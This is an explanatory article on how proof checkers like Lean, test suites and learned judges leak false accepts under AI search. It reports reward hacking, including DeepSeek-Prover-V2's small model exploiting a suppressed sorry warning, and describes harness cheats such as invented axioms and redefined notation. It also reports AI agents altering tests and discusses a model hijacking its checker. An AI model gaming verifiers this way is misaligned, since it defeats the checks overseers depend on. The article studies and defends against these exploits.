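# What loopholes in proof checkers imply for AI search against tests, simulators and learned judges

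## What does it mean to search against a verifier, and why are proof checkers the strictest ones?

In July 2026, the proof assistant Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language, accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof was false and exploited a bug in Lean's checking code, according to the developers' account quoted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

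Lean is among the strictest automatic checkers in use. Most AI systems search or train against weaker ones: unit tests for code, simulators for robots and engineering designs, and trained models that grade text. If a wrong answer can get past Lean, what should people expect from these systems?

### Generating and checking

A verifier is any automatic procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate output. Verifiers are useful because checking an answer often takes far less work than finding it. Anyone can multiply two primes to confirm a factorisation that took months of computing to find. A model that is usually wrong can therefore still be useful if a reliable verifier rejects its errors. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) describe and dispute the resulting hope that weaker models might match stronger ones simply by trying again until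 their output passes a verifier such as a set of unit tests.

The simplest search is repeated sampling. The model writes many complete answers to one problem, software submits each to the verifier, and the first accepted answer is used. The verdict on one answer does not affect the next. The number of tries, called the search budget, can be large. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 samples per problem on sets of mathematics questions. When developers use the same procedure to make training data, keeping the accepted outputs and discarding the rest, it is called rejection sampling.

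Tree search consults the verifier while it builds a proof. NanoProof (Kripner and Straka, 2026), a prover for Lean, uses a neural network to read the current state of a proof (the facts available and the goals still open) and propose several next steps. Lean executes each step immediately. The search drops the invalid steps and turns the valid ones into new branches. A second output of the network, the critic, estimates how much proof remains below each branch, so the search can focus on branches that seem closest to completion. Some steps split a goal in two, as induction does with its base case and inductive case. The search can explore the two parts separately, but it must prove both. Kripner and Straka contrast this with provers that write out a whole proof and use Lean only to check the end result, so the model has to infer what each step did.

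*VERITAS* (2026) falls between the two. Its model writes whole candidate proofs. When Lean rejects one, the search keeps the steps before the failing line if Lean confirms them, and continues from there. It also replaces the failing step with a fixed set of automatic tactics and resubmits the repaired proof. The search stops once Lean accepts a candidate.

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the model itself. The verdict becomes a reward, a number that training is meant to increase. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that the reward in theorem proving is typically a yes or no on the completed proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that also subtracts one point for each step, so short proofs receive higher rewards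 than long ones. Its developers had a language model translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into some 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them, and its network trained on the successful attempts. The main training phase used the equivalent of about 80,000 days on a single TPU, Google's AI chip, spread over many chips. Nobody can read proofs at that rate, so Lean's verdict determines which attempts count as successes.

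A system can also combine these methods. AlphaProof runs a tree search inside its training loop, and for each of the hardest problems it starts a new round of reinforcement learning on variants of that problem.

### Two kinds of error

A verifier can reject a correct output (a false reject) or accept an incorrect one (a false accept). A false reject wastes some computing time because the search has to try again. A false accept does much more harm because the search stops and returns an incorrect output marked as verified. In reinforcement learning, a false accept also rewards the model for the incorrect output, which makes it more likely to produce similar ones. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets its reward through false accepts instead of doing the intended task.

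A verifier is sound if it never makes a false accept. It can still make false rejects, and a program that rejected everything would be sound but useless. Lean's checker has a milder limitation. Its developers acknowledge in *Elaboration and Compilation*, part of the official Lean Language Reference, that someone can construct inputs on which the checker never finishes, but they add that this doesn't affect logical soundness. A prover that encounters such an input runs out of time and moves on.

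A leak is a flaw in the verifier, or in the software around it, that lets wrong outputs be accepted. The leak rate is the chance that a sampled output is both wrong and accepted. It depends on both the model and the verifier. For example, a flaw in a test suite does no harm as long as the model never writes a wrong program that passes because of it.

### One theorem on its way through Lean

What makes Lean strict is easiest to see with a very small theorem. Zulip Chat Archive (2026), a record of the Lean community's discussions, preserves one that Henrik Böving used as a test case:

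`theorem mp : ∀ (P Q : Prop), P → (P → Q) → Q`

For any propositions P and Q, if P holds and P implies Q, then Q holds. Lean treats each proposition as a type, which in programming means a kind of data, and a proof of the proposition as an object of that type. A proof of "P implies Q" is therefore a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Böving's proof takes a proof of P, named `hp`, and a proof of the implication, named `hpq`, and applies `hpq` to `hp`, written as `hpq hp`.

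**Source text and elaborator.** A parser turns the typed characters into a syntax tree, and a large program, the elaborator, translates the tree into Lean's much simpler core language. The result is a proof term, a data structure that holds the entire argument with nothing left implicit. Here the elaborator has little to do beyond filling in types:

`fun (P Q : Prop) (hp : P) (hpq : P → Q) => hpq hp`

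The elaborator does a lot in serious proofs because it runs the tactics, which are small programs that each advance a proof by a step. AI provers mostly write tactics and let Lean produce the term. Tactics may contain bugs, and users may add their own, but The Lean Language Reference points out that this doesn't threaten soundness, because each tactic has to produce a term that passes a later check. So in principle nobody needs to trust the elaborator for the proof, but people do need to trust it for the statement, because it determines which formal proposition the typed words become.

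The **kernel** is the small program that makes that later check. It works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the theorem as stated. Since `hpq` has type P → Q and `hp` has type P, applying `hpq` to `hp` gives a term of type Q. Adding back the four arguments gives a term whose type is exactly the statement of `mp`. If the proof ended in `hp` alone, the result would have type P instead of Q. The elaborator would normally report this mismatch first, but the kernel would reject the term even if a faulty elaborator let it through.

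The kernel does not search or guess. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own checkers, connects this design with the "de Bruijn criterion", which allows a proof assistant to search for proofs by any method, however complicated, as long as it produces a term that a small program can check. A reader therefore doesn't have to trust a neural network with billions of parameters that helped find a proof, at least when the proof is exported from Lean and checked separately. Without the export, the reader also relies on the parts of Lean outside the kernel. Readers can compare verdicts from independent kernels written in Rust and in Lean itself.

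When the kernel accepts a proof, it establishes only that the statement follows from the axioms the proof uses, and Lean lets users declare any axiom they like. Lean's *Axioms* declares a contradiction as an axiom and then proves in one line that 2 equals 5. The placeholder `sorry`, which stands for a missing proof, also relies on an axiom, one that supplies an object of any type. A term containing `sorry` therefore has the right type, and the kernel accepts it even though the theorem is still unproved.

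Lean handles this by recording the axioms behind each theorem. The command `#print axioms` lists them, including those used by the theorem's lemmas. For `mp` the list is empty. Ordinary mathematics uses up to three standard axioms, `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`, which mathematicians regard as harmless. Any other axiom needs an explanation. Some tactics run compiled code for a heavy calculation and enter the answer as an axiom, so the proof relies on the whole compiler being correct. Printing the list is also useful because the blue ticks in Lean's editor appear even when a theorem depends on a lemma that uses `sorry`, as The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns.

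The ticks and the list of axioms are usually enough for a person at a screen. An automatic search also needs a **harness**, which submits the proof, reads the verdict and turns it into a score. Lean's recommended tool for this is comparator. The person who sets the problem writes the theorem in a trusted "challenge" file with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the prover supplies a "solution" file. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package registry, comparator builds both files inside a sandbox that restricts what their code can do to the machine, then exports the results. It accepts the solution only if the statements match, down to the definitions they use, the proof uses no axioms outside a permitted list, and the kernel accepts the solution when it is run again. In leanprover's *Lean Eval*, a benchmark from Lean's developers, a problem counts as solved exactly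 when comparator accepts.

The precautions matter even for a line like `hpq hp`, because building a Lean file can run its author's arbitrary code, and a proof could be written to change what the theorem's words mean. For this purpose, the manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with "malicious" ones, whatever the intentions behind them, and lists unaligned AI among the cases that call for comparator.

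The trusted base is everything that must still work correctly for an accepted proof to deserve trust. It includes Lean's logic and the kernel's code. If a second kernel also checks the proof, trust in the one kernel's code is replaced by the assumption that no flaw or combination of flaws gets a proof past both. The trusted base also includes Comparator, the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware. Two less obvious components appear in the release notes of The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026): the runtime that manages memory for the official kernel, and GMP, an outside library for arithmetic with very large numbers. Finally, the challenge file must be trusted, since a person has to have written down the right theorem. This list is longer than the phrase "small kernel" suggests, but it excludes the AI model, its training and every tactic it used.

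### Four kinds of verifier side by side

The other verifiers also compare an output with something, and an acceptance is worth only as much as that comparison.

| Verifier | What acceptance establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A derivation of the formal statement exists, from the listed axioms | Whether the formal statement is the one people meant |
| Test suite | The program behaved as expected on the tested inputs | Its behaviour on every other input |
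| Simulator | The design or action scored well in a modelled world | Whether the real world agrees with the model, and whether the score measures the goal |
| Learned judge | A trained model approved the output | Whether the output is right |

`mp` holds for all propositions P and Q, and the kernel can verify this in one finite check because it checks the reasoning instead of trying cases. A test suite tries cases, so a sorting function can pass on twenty lists of distinct numbers and still lose an item whenever a number occurs twice. *Large Language Monkeys* describes unit tests as a black-box method, which checks what a program returns but not how it got there, and rates them less comprehensive than proof checkers.

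A simulator can run a robot's controller through millions of falls and recoveries, far more than any laboratory could stage, but all of them depend on the simulator's model of friction and contact. A learned judge may have no written rule for its verdicts. Among learned judges, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) lists reward models that grade a final answer or the separate steps towards it, generative verifiers that write their assessment as text, and ensembles of weak verifiers. Hubert and colleagues contrast Lean with the machine checking of informal proofs, which currently means comparing final answers with known solutions, or having systems that nobody can fully trust compare the reasoning with a reference proof.

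A proof checker can accept a false proof of the statement it is given only if some part of its trusted base fails. A test suite, however, can accept a wrong program even when every part of the suite works perfectly, because the error may be on an input that nobody tried. Unless the tests cover every possible input, the suite can be sound only for the claim "this program passes these tests", not for "this program is correct". Similarly, a simulator can compute its score correctly and still rate a useless design highly, and a judge can approve a wrong answer while running exactly as its training left it. Lean's developers can at least state what it would mean for their checker to be sound, and recognise a single accepted proof of a contradiction as a breach of soundness.

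## What loopholes have been found in proof checkers, and how were they found?

False proofs have got past Lean through the kernel, the compiled code that some tactics use for heavy calculations, the front end that translates source text and prints messages, and the harness that reads the result.

How much a case shows about training depends on the purpose of the search. When someone asks a model to look for bugs and it finds one, we learn that the flaw exists and that the model can find it on request, but we learn little about whether a prover in training would ever run into it. Evidence about training has to come from models that were rewarded for accepted proofs and ended up producing false ones. Two of the cases below fit this description, and they involve the front end and the harness. The kernel case that comes closest is the Collatz "disproof", but it is uncertain what its author asked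 the model to do.

### The kernel

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers released a new version to fix a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of False, or of any other statement.

The cause was a missing check on free variables, which stand for objects that nobody has supplied. In the proof term for `mp`, the part beginning with `fun` introduces `hp` and `hpq` before the term uses them. Without that part, `hpq hp` would still look like a proof of Q, but it would depend on a proof of P and a proof of the implication, neither of which exists. The kernel already rejected terms with free variables in theorems and ordinary definitions, but not in opaque declarations, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs.

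An attacker could exploit this only with a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel. A metaprogram is code that runs while Lean processes a file and can pass declarations directly to the kernel. Such a metaprogram can already corrupt Lean's verdict by cruder means, so the developers concluded that the bug gave attackers nothing new. Comparator was safe because it exports the proof first and runs the kernel on the export. The release notes credit Hulin and the model but don't describe how they worked. Someone who uses a model to find a bug and then reports it was probably looking for bugs, so we can learn little from this case about provers in training.

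The bug behind the Collatz "disproof" was worse because it survived the export. Ramana Kumar published the AI-assisted proof, which contained no `sorry`, on 25 July 2026. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False and reported the bug, according to the postmortem that skybrian-links quotes.

The flaw was in how the kernel treated nested inductive types. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. A tree, for instance, might be a node with a list of smaller trees attached. This type is nested because its definition mentions trees inside another type, the list. To handle it, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, in effect a list that can only hold trees, and works with that instead.

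The surrounding type may have a phantom parameter, which is one that its contents never mention. For example, a list type might include a number that the list doesn't store. The kernel dropped phantom parameters when it generated the auxiliary type, so it never checked what the user had written for them. A user could put in an ill-typed term, which breaks Lean's typing rules, and use it to derive a contradiction.

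Lean's elaborator does check these arguments, so the same definition written in ordinary Lean would have produced an error. The exploit bypassed the elaborator by using a metaprogram to send the definition to the kernel. The kernel is meant to catch the elaborator's mistakes, but here it missed one that the elaborator would have caught.

The developers describe the bug as an implementation error and say that Lean's underlying theory has no hole. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* gives a reason to be less comfortable with that distinction. It records a bet between two practitioners, Max and Thomas, on whether a false AI-written proof will fool experienced Lean users within a year. Thomas, who reviews metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, wishes Lean had a type theory that could be written down in full, to replace "whatever the kernel accepts" as the definition. He considers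 inductive types, especially nested ones, a vulnerable spot. Researchers still study them, and they are among the last parts left to formalise in lean4lean, a project to build a verified Lean kernel.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) acknowledges that Comparator did not stop the Collatz exploit. The usual protection against this kind of failure is a second, independently written kernel. But Kumar's proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check phantom parameters, but it had a different bug in how it checked projections, which are expressions that take one field out of a structure. It failed to verify the name of the structure's type. A single bad expression therefore got past both checkers, because the official kernel never inspected it and the old nanoda accepted it.

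The two bugs were unrelated. Jeremy Chen had reported the one in nanoda, and a fix had been available for a week when Gopinathan reported the one in the official kernel. An up-to-date nanoda would therefore have rejected the proof. Lean4lean would not have helped, because its code for inductive types was ported from the official kernel and has the same bug.

The available evidence points more towards a deliberate exploit by Kumar than towards a model that was asked only to settle the conjecture and reached the kernel bug by itself. The release notes credit Kumar with discovering the issue and showing that it could be combined with the nanoda bug. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* claims that he found the bug and used it "cheekily" to publicise his company, which uses Candle, a verified proof checker that he helped write. That account is second-hand, though, and the model may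 still have come across the flaw first, with Kumar then recognising what it had done.

Kumar believes the exploit appeared so soon after the nanoda report by coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had only just become available, which would explain why two people found two bugs at about the same time. The case shows that a person working with a model could get a false proof past two kernels, but it is weak evidence that a model rewarded only for proving theorems would do the same.

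*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* reports that everyone who reviewed the proof could tell it was a cheat, and so could Anthropic's model Claude. Thomas describes two simple ways to expose it, because the faulty definition produces an error when someone writes it out as ordinary source text or tries to inspect it in Lean's editor. These tests help an automatic search only if someone has built them into the harness.

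Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August 2026, fixed both bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists five soundness fixes, including those two, and a sixth change for a "possible" soundness issue. Two of the five bugs could let a false proof past comparator if the user didn't also run an external checker such as nanoda. One was the Collatz bug. The other concerned universe levels, the numbered levels into which Lean sorts its types. Propositions have their own level with special rules, and the kernel could fail to recognise that a level written as a formula might equal that level.

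One of the remaining fixes prevents a name clash. The kernel gives the auxiliary types for nested definitions internal names containing `_nested`, and a user could choose a name that conflicted with them. The kernel now rejects such names.

Most of the fixes came after the Collatz report, as their numbering shows, so part of this cluster probably reflects developers going over the same code more carefully. The cluster therefore doesn't measure how often AI provers exploit Lean. As recently as December 2025, Jason Rute, a researcher on AI provers, wrote in the Zulip Chat Archive that it had been "rare so far" for AI systems to exploit Lean's quirks to make a bad proof look believable.

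OpenAI has also reported soundness bugs to the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max wonders whether people found all of these deliberately or whether some turned up because a model was hacking its reward in training. A confirmed example of such reward hacking would be much stronger evidence than the Collatz case, because it would show that training on accepted proofs can lead a model to find a kernel bug.

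### Compiled evaluation

Some tactics, such as `native_decide`, accept the result of compiled code as an axiom. This is safe only if the compiled code always agrees with the function's logical definition. If the two disagree on any input, a user can prove both answers, which is a contradiction.

The security company Trail of Bits found such a disagreement while its staff were testing a new code-review skill with GPT-5.6. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* traces it to `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a low-level function that cuts a piece out of a string. When someone requests one byte at an extremely large position, the logical definition returns the empty string because there is nothing there, but the compiled code returned the entire original string.

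The researchers gave the function a string containing the words "a truly marvelous proof". They used Lean's ordinary evaluator to prove that the slice was empty, and `native_decide` to prove that the same slice contained the whole phrase. Together, these results made an empty string equal to a non-empty one, and from this contradiction they derived Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof fit in a screenshot, and Lean's editor marked it with blue ticks. The flaw affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

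One of the axioms behind the theorem recorded a wrong result from the compiled code. The theorem did follow from its axioms, so this isn't a kernel bug. The command `#print axioms` lists the faulty axiom, which `native_decide` had added, after the three standard ones. Comparator would reject the proof unless its settings permitted that axiom.

The model in this case was reviewing code, not proving a theorem for a reward. But the result shows the risk of permitting `native_decide` in a training harness. A prover could then exploit any function whose compiled version differs from its definition, without needing a flaw in the small kernel. Low-level code for strings and numbers has many more places for such a bug than the kernel does. A harness that checks only for error messages or blue ticks would also miss a false proof obtained this way.

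### The front end

The Chinese company DeepSeek announced DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at the end of April 2025, in versions with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters. It reported that the prover had solved 49 of the 657 problems in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems written in Lean. Jiang, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2025) discussed the result in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, and soon found something wrong with it, although nobody had asked the prover to look for bugs.

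Wang Jingting noticed that both proofs in the paper's Appendix B used `apply?` and otherwise seemed to prove nothing of substance. `apply?` is an interactive tactic that searches Lean's library for results that might help with the current goal and lists them as suggestions. If none of them finishes the goal, the tactic closes it with `sorry`. Eric Wieser explained that it does this because users would otherwise see an annoying error about a goal they are still working on. Lean is then supposed to warn that the theorem uses `sorry`.

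In Lean 4.9.0, the version that DeepSeek used, this warning could fail to appear. Thomas Zhu and others on the forum worked out why after two days of tests. In versions up to 4.12.0, a failed `apply?` suppressed the warnings and errors that should have come after it. In a simple case, such as a one-line attempt to prove False, the warning still appeared. But it could disappear when the proof also contained an expression whose universe level Lean couldn't determine. `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that turns the size of a set into an ordinary number, had this effect. Lean then failed to add the theorem to its environment, the record of everything defined and proved so far, and also suppressed the error message about that failure.

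The file therefore built without an error or a warning about `sorry`, and the kernel never checked the theorem. Forum users confirmed this behaviour for two false proofs, one from the paper's appendix and one from DeepSeek's released solutions to miniF2F, a set of school competition problems. The other proof in the appendix used the same combination, but its indentation was broken as printed and Zhu couldn't get it to run.

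DeepSeek's harness apparently accepted a proof if Lean reported no problems. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the earlier DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, said that its harness relied on Lean's warning messages, and he expected that V2's did the same. Some other common checks would also have missed the false proof. Rute (2025) went through these checks for DeepSeek in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, and other forum members ran most of them.

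| Check | Does it catch the false proof in Lean 4.9.0? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Building the file | No | No error or `sorry` warning appears |
| `#print axioms` | Yes | Lean reports that it knows no theorem of that name |
| lean4checker, which runs compiled proofs through the kernel again | Not when used alone | The theorem is missing, so there is nothing to check |
| Comparing the submission with a reference file | Yes | The required theorem is absent |

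`#print axioms` catches the proof only by accident, because it can't find the theorem and stops before listing any axioms. lean4checker is normally more rigorous, and Rute calls it the gold standard in general, but it is no use unless something else confirms that the expected theorem is in the file.

The loophole had little effect on DeepSeek's published scores. Only one of the 439 miniF2F solutions it released used `apply?`. The forum member GasStationManager ran them all through SafeVerify, a tool that compares each submission with a reference file, and all the others passed. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, used the same tool to check the 49 PutnamBench proofs, which also passed. He then lowered the score to 47 because two of the problems had faulty formal statements that made them too easy.

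The effect was larger for the smaller model. In August 2025, forum members reported that DeepSeek had revised its paper. In the new version, DeepSeek conceded that the 7-billion-parameter model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, but maintained that the behaviour was "noticeably absent" from the larger model's outputs. GasStationManager doubted the second claim because he had understood that the released miniF2F solutions came from the larger model, and one of them used the bug. That solution was missing from the updated release, and the number of problems the larger model had solved in one category had dropped from 18 of 18 to 17. This supports his suspicion, but it is still an inference from the files.

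Other explanations in the thread turned out to be wrong. Rute first suggested that the model had found a subtle bug in `#print axioms` itself. Zhu had found such a bug while examining one of the model's proofs in a newer version of Lean, where the command reported that an unproved theorem depended on no axioms. But the bug arrived with Lean 4.19.0, long after the version that DeepSeek used, so the model can't have exploited it. Another theory was that `apply?` had printed so many suggestions, about 800 lines in one test, that a limit on the number of messages cut off the warning. Auguste Poiroux at first believed that tests confirmed this, but then found that the interface prints every message; the warning was missing from Lean's own output.

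These two bugs show why one check is rarely enough. Building the file reveals the bug that Zhu found, because Lean prints an error, but not the one that DeepSeek's model used. Running `#print axioms` reveals only the second. Zhu recommended doing both, but admitted that this was an ad hoc solution that the next bug might get past.

It is less clear how the model came to write such proofs. Zhu initially attributed much of it to coincidence. He changed his mind because the 7-billion-parameter model used `Cardinal.toNat` "completely out of the blue", and because the trick required exactly this function. DeepSeek's original paper had described the habit as peculiar to the smaller model, which had solved some problems that the larger one could not, and in hindsight this was a warning sign. Rute concluded that the model had learned the combination. According to forum members, the revised paper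 accepts that this was reward hacking.

Rute had earlier raised a good objection, however. The trick can close practically any goal, so a model that had mastered it should have used it everywhere, but only one of the 439 miniF2F solutions contained it. Leni Aniva guessed that training had stopped before the model came to use the trick widely. The trick may also have been more common than the published files show, since they contain only one solution for each solved problem. Only DeepSeek's training records could show when the model began using the trick and how fast its use spread.

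Still, nobody had asked this model to attack Lean, and it didn't need to understand the bug. In the discussion under Rute's list, GasStationManager argued that any model trained by reinforcement learning will use an exploit it finds, because to the model the exploit is a correct proof. The harness gave the exploit the same reward as a real proof. Despite the small numbers, the case is worth taking seriously mainly because a prover reached the exploit through ordinary trial and error, even though it depended on both a bug that people would hardly notice in normal use and a harness that relied on messages.

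Jiang and colleagues also recorded a dispute about who was at fault. Patrick Massot objected to the term "soundness bug", which he reserved for kernel failures. He considered `#print axioms` a convenience command and mainly blamed DeepSeek, because its pipeline never made sure the kernel had accepted the proof. Rute agreed that the kernel was fine but replied that hardly any Lean users check their proofs externally. Zhu added that people expect `#print axioms` to be correct, and that earlier claims about formal proofs, including AlphaProof's, had usually relied on it.

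Massot's usage is the right one for judging Lean's logic, and by that standard DeepSeek's model did not compromise Lean's soundness. The distinction matters little for training, because the reward comes from the whole chain of software and a false accept anywhere in it reinforces the same behaviour. A similar disagreement arose over the repair. Zhu wanted `apply?` to stop closing goals that it hadn't solved, which he thought would help people as well as models. Massot did not want Lean to become less pleasant for people for the sake of AI agents, and preferred a separate option for the agents.

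### The harness

A harness can also reward false proofs when every part of Lean works as intended. Rute said his team's earlier prover, Graph2Tac, had run into an axiom of False that the team hadn't checked for. A harness that ignores axioms will count a proof from such an axiom as a success.

A submission can also change the meaning of the statement being proved. David Xu demonstrated this in the thread by Jiang and colleagues by redefining Lean's square root notation to return its input unchanged, which let him prove that the square root of 2 equals 2. The theorem looked the same on the page, but the kernel checked only that 2 equals 2. SafeVerify detected the change because it compares the compiled statement with the one in the reference file. Although a person produced this example, it matters for any system in which the model writes code that comes before the theorem, for example to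 introduce helpful lemmas.

The Meituan LongCat Team (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, had to deal with cheats of this type when training the model of that name. The open model has 560 billion parameters and translates problems into Lean, sketches proofs and completes them. Its harness sends each proof to a Lean server, which returns one of three verdicts: the proof fails, it compiles but contains `sorry`, or it passes. A pass means that Lean found no errors or unproved statements in the submitted file, but the file may not prove the theorem that the team set.

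The paper describes several types of cheat that exploit this. A submission may alter the theorem or its conditions, set up a special context in which the code compiles differently, or include axioms that the model invented. In each case the server's verdict on the submitted file can be correct, and the error is to treat it as a verdict on the original problem.

In response, the team added a separate legality check. A small parser converts the original formal statement and the submission into syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code, and the harness requires the two to match strictly. The team keeps finished proofs as training data only if they pass both Lean and this check. It also applies the check in reinforcement learning, and tests for consistency with the original theorem when measuring the model's benchmark scores.

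As with DeepSeek, the search was for accepted proofs. The training tasks were to formalise problems and prove them, and *LongCat-Flash-Prover* calls the unwanted solutions reward hacking. These are the easiest of the loopholes for a model to find because they require no bug in Lean. Inventing an axiom or weakening a condition takes far less ingenuity than sending a malformed type to the kernel.

The remedy may be incomplete. The LongCat team describes the checks as a way to eliminate reward hacking, but that is the developers' own account of their system. A parser works from the text of the file, and Xu's example shows that a theorem's text can stay the same while its meaning changes. To catch this, the parser has to recognise the surrounding code that causes the change. That is difficult in Lean because users can redefine almost any part of its syntax. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness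 bug* notes that a file can even replace the code that processes the word `theorem`. Comparator and SafeVerify have an advantage because they compare the statements after Lean has translated them, when a redefined symbol no longer looks like the original.

Forum members also discussed a more direct attack, in which a model takes over the program that checks its proofs and makes it report success every time. Xu pointed out that this might be possible because Lean code can run operating-system commands. Zhu thought it very unlikely because the training data contained no examples. Alex Meiburg replied that a model with broad pretraining had certainly seen Lean code that communicates with the operating system, and that AI agents had already altered tests they could not pass. Zhu accepted the criticism. Neither knew of a prover that had done this, and Meiburg saw no need to worry until one called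 the operating system. Comparator's sandbox addresses this risk, but a parser that only compares theorem statements does not.

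## How does more search turn a rare false accept into a common one?

Only one of the 439 miniF2F solutions that DeepSeek released used its prover's trick. Whether a loophole used this rarely stays harmless depends on how many outputs the search tries and how often the model can produce a correct one.

### The arithmetic of repeated sampling

Take one problem and a model that writes independent attempts at it. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right and the verifier accepts it. Let q be the leak rate, the chance that an attempt is wrong and the verifier accepts it anyway. The verifier then rejects an attempt with probability 1 − p − q, and it rejects N attempts in a row with probability (1 − p − q)^N. The chance that the search finds anything it can return is therefore

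1 − (1 − p − q)^N.

For the first accept to come on attempt k and be false, the verifier must reject k − 1 attempts and then accept a wrong one, which has probability (1 − p − q)^(k − 1) × q. Adding these probabilities for k = 1 to N gives

q/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N].

The bracket is the chance of at least one accept. Dividing by it gives q/(p + q), the chance that the first accept is false given that there is one, which does not depend on N. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.0001, about one accept in a thousand is false, whether the budget is ten attempts or ten million.

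A larger search budget increases the number of problems that end with an accepted answer. The extra accepts are nearly all correct on problems where p is well above q. If p is zero, every accept is false, and a large enough budget will produce one.

Suppose a model works on 100 problems. On 50 of them p is 0.1. The other 50 are unsolvable for it, either because they are too hard or because the formal statement is false. The leak rate is 0.0001 on all 100. The formulas give these expected results:

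| Attempts per problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.01 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 32.6 | 0.08 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 49.9 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 50.0 | 4.8 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 50.0 | 31.7 | 39% |

By 100 attempts the model has solved nearly everything it can solve. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts adds about 31 accepted answers, practically all of them wrong. Someone who watched only the number of accepted problems would see it climb from 50 to 82 and might conclude that the extra attempts had solved more problems.

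On an unsolvable problem, the chance of at least one false accept in N attempts is close to N × q, where q is the chance of a false accept per attempt, as long as that product is small. A verifier that is good enough for a hundred attempts can therefore be useless for ten thousand. Keeping false accepts below 1% of the unsolvable problems at 10,000 attempts would require a q of about one in a million.

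### Which accepted answers deserve suspicion

Real problem sets also divide into easy and hard problems. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tests Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. On average, 27% of the model's tries at a problem succeed. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries at each would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

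The best argument for large budgets is that a model can still solve problems it almost never gets right. With far more samples, it produces at least one right answer for 98% of the problems. A perfect verifier would find these answers, but with an imperfect one, the result depends on whether p or q is larger on each hard problem. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and gets a wrong answer past the verifier just as often, half of the accepts are false at any budget.

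The same paper proves a bound that shows when a leak can be ignored. Compared with a verifier that never accepts wrong answers and rejects the same share of right ones, an imperfect verifier lowers the success rate by at most N times the average chance that it accepts a wrong answer. Search with a small budget therefore succeeds almost as often as it would with a sound verifier, but as the budget grows, the success rate levels off, at p/(p + q) for a single problem.

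Stroebl and colleagues described this ceiling in 2024 and concluded that a weak model can't always catch up with a strong one by making more attempts. No number of attempts is enough if the weak model's accepted answers are right less often than the strong model's first attempts. They also noticed that the share of false accepts rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt is independent of the previous ones. This happens because easy tasks are mostly solved early, so a task that is still unsolved after several rejections is probably a hard one, where a false accept is more likely.

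Stroebl and colleagues modelled search against an imperfect verifier, using a mix of easy and hard tasks. In the version fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on a set of programming problems, 58% of tasks are easy, and the language model solves an easy task on 87% of its tries and a hard one on 13%. The verifier accepts every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. An answer accepted on the first attempt is then wrong about 16% of the time, compared with 42% for one first accepted on the second attempt and 58% on the third. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the search should stop after two attempts, even if computing is free. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm, they find that it is best not to try at all with almost all the language models they studied.

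These values describe a very leaky verifier. With a proof checker, the same effect would appear much later, at budgets in the thousands or millions. In their experiments, the increase was steep for Llama-3.1-70B and gradual for the Code Llama family, a difference they could not explain.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on mathematics problems. They grouped the problems by how many attempts the model needed before the verifier accepted an answer, then had human experts reassess a sample of the accepted answers. The experts rejected 28% of those accepted after two attempts, 35% after three or four, and 49% after five to eight. Two language models judging accepted answers from the same groups found far fewer errors, 24% and 13% in the five-to-eight group, so an automatic audit would have understated the problem.

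Such errors also get into training data. Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. When they sampled 2 answers per problem, they got 5,246 pairs, and the trained model averaged 21.7 on five mathematics benchmarks. When they sampled 16, they got 16,241 pairs, but the average fell to 20.7. They attribute the drop to lucky guesses, in which the final answer is right but the reasoning is wrong. By their own theory, the rarity of the added answers could also explain it. A rare answer is far from what the model usually writes, so learning it requires a larger and less stable change, even when the answer is right. The one-point drop doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

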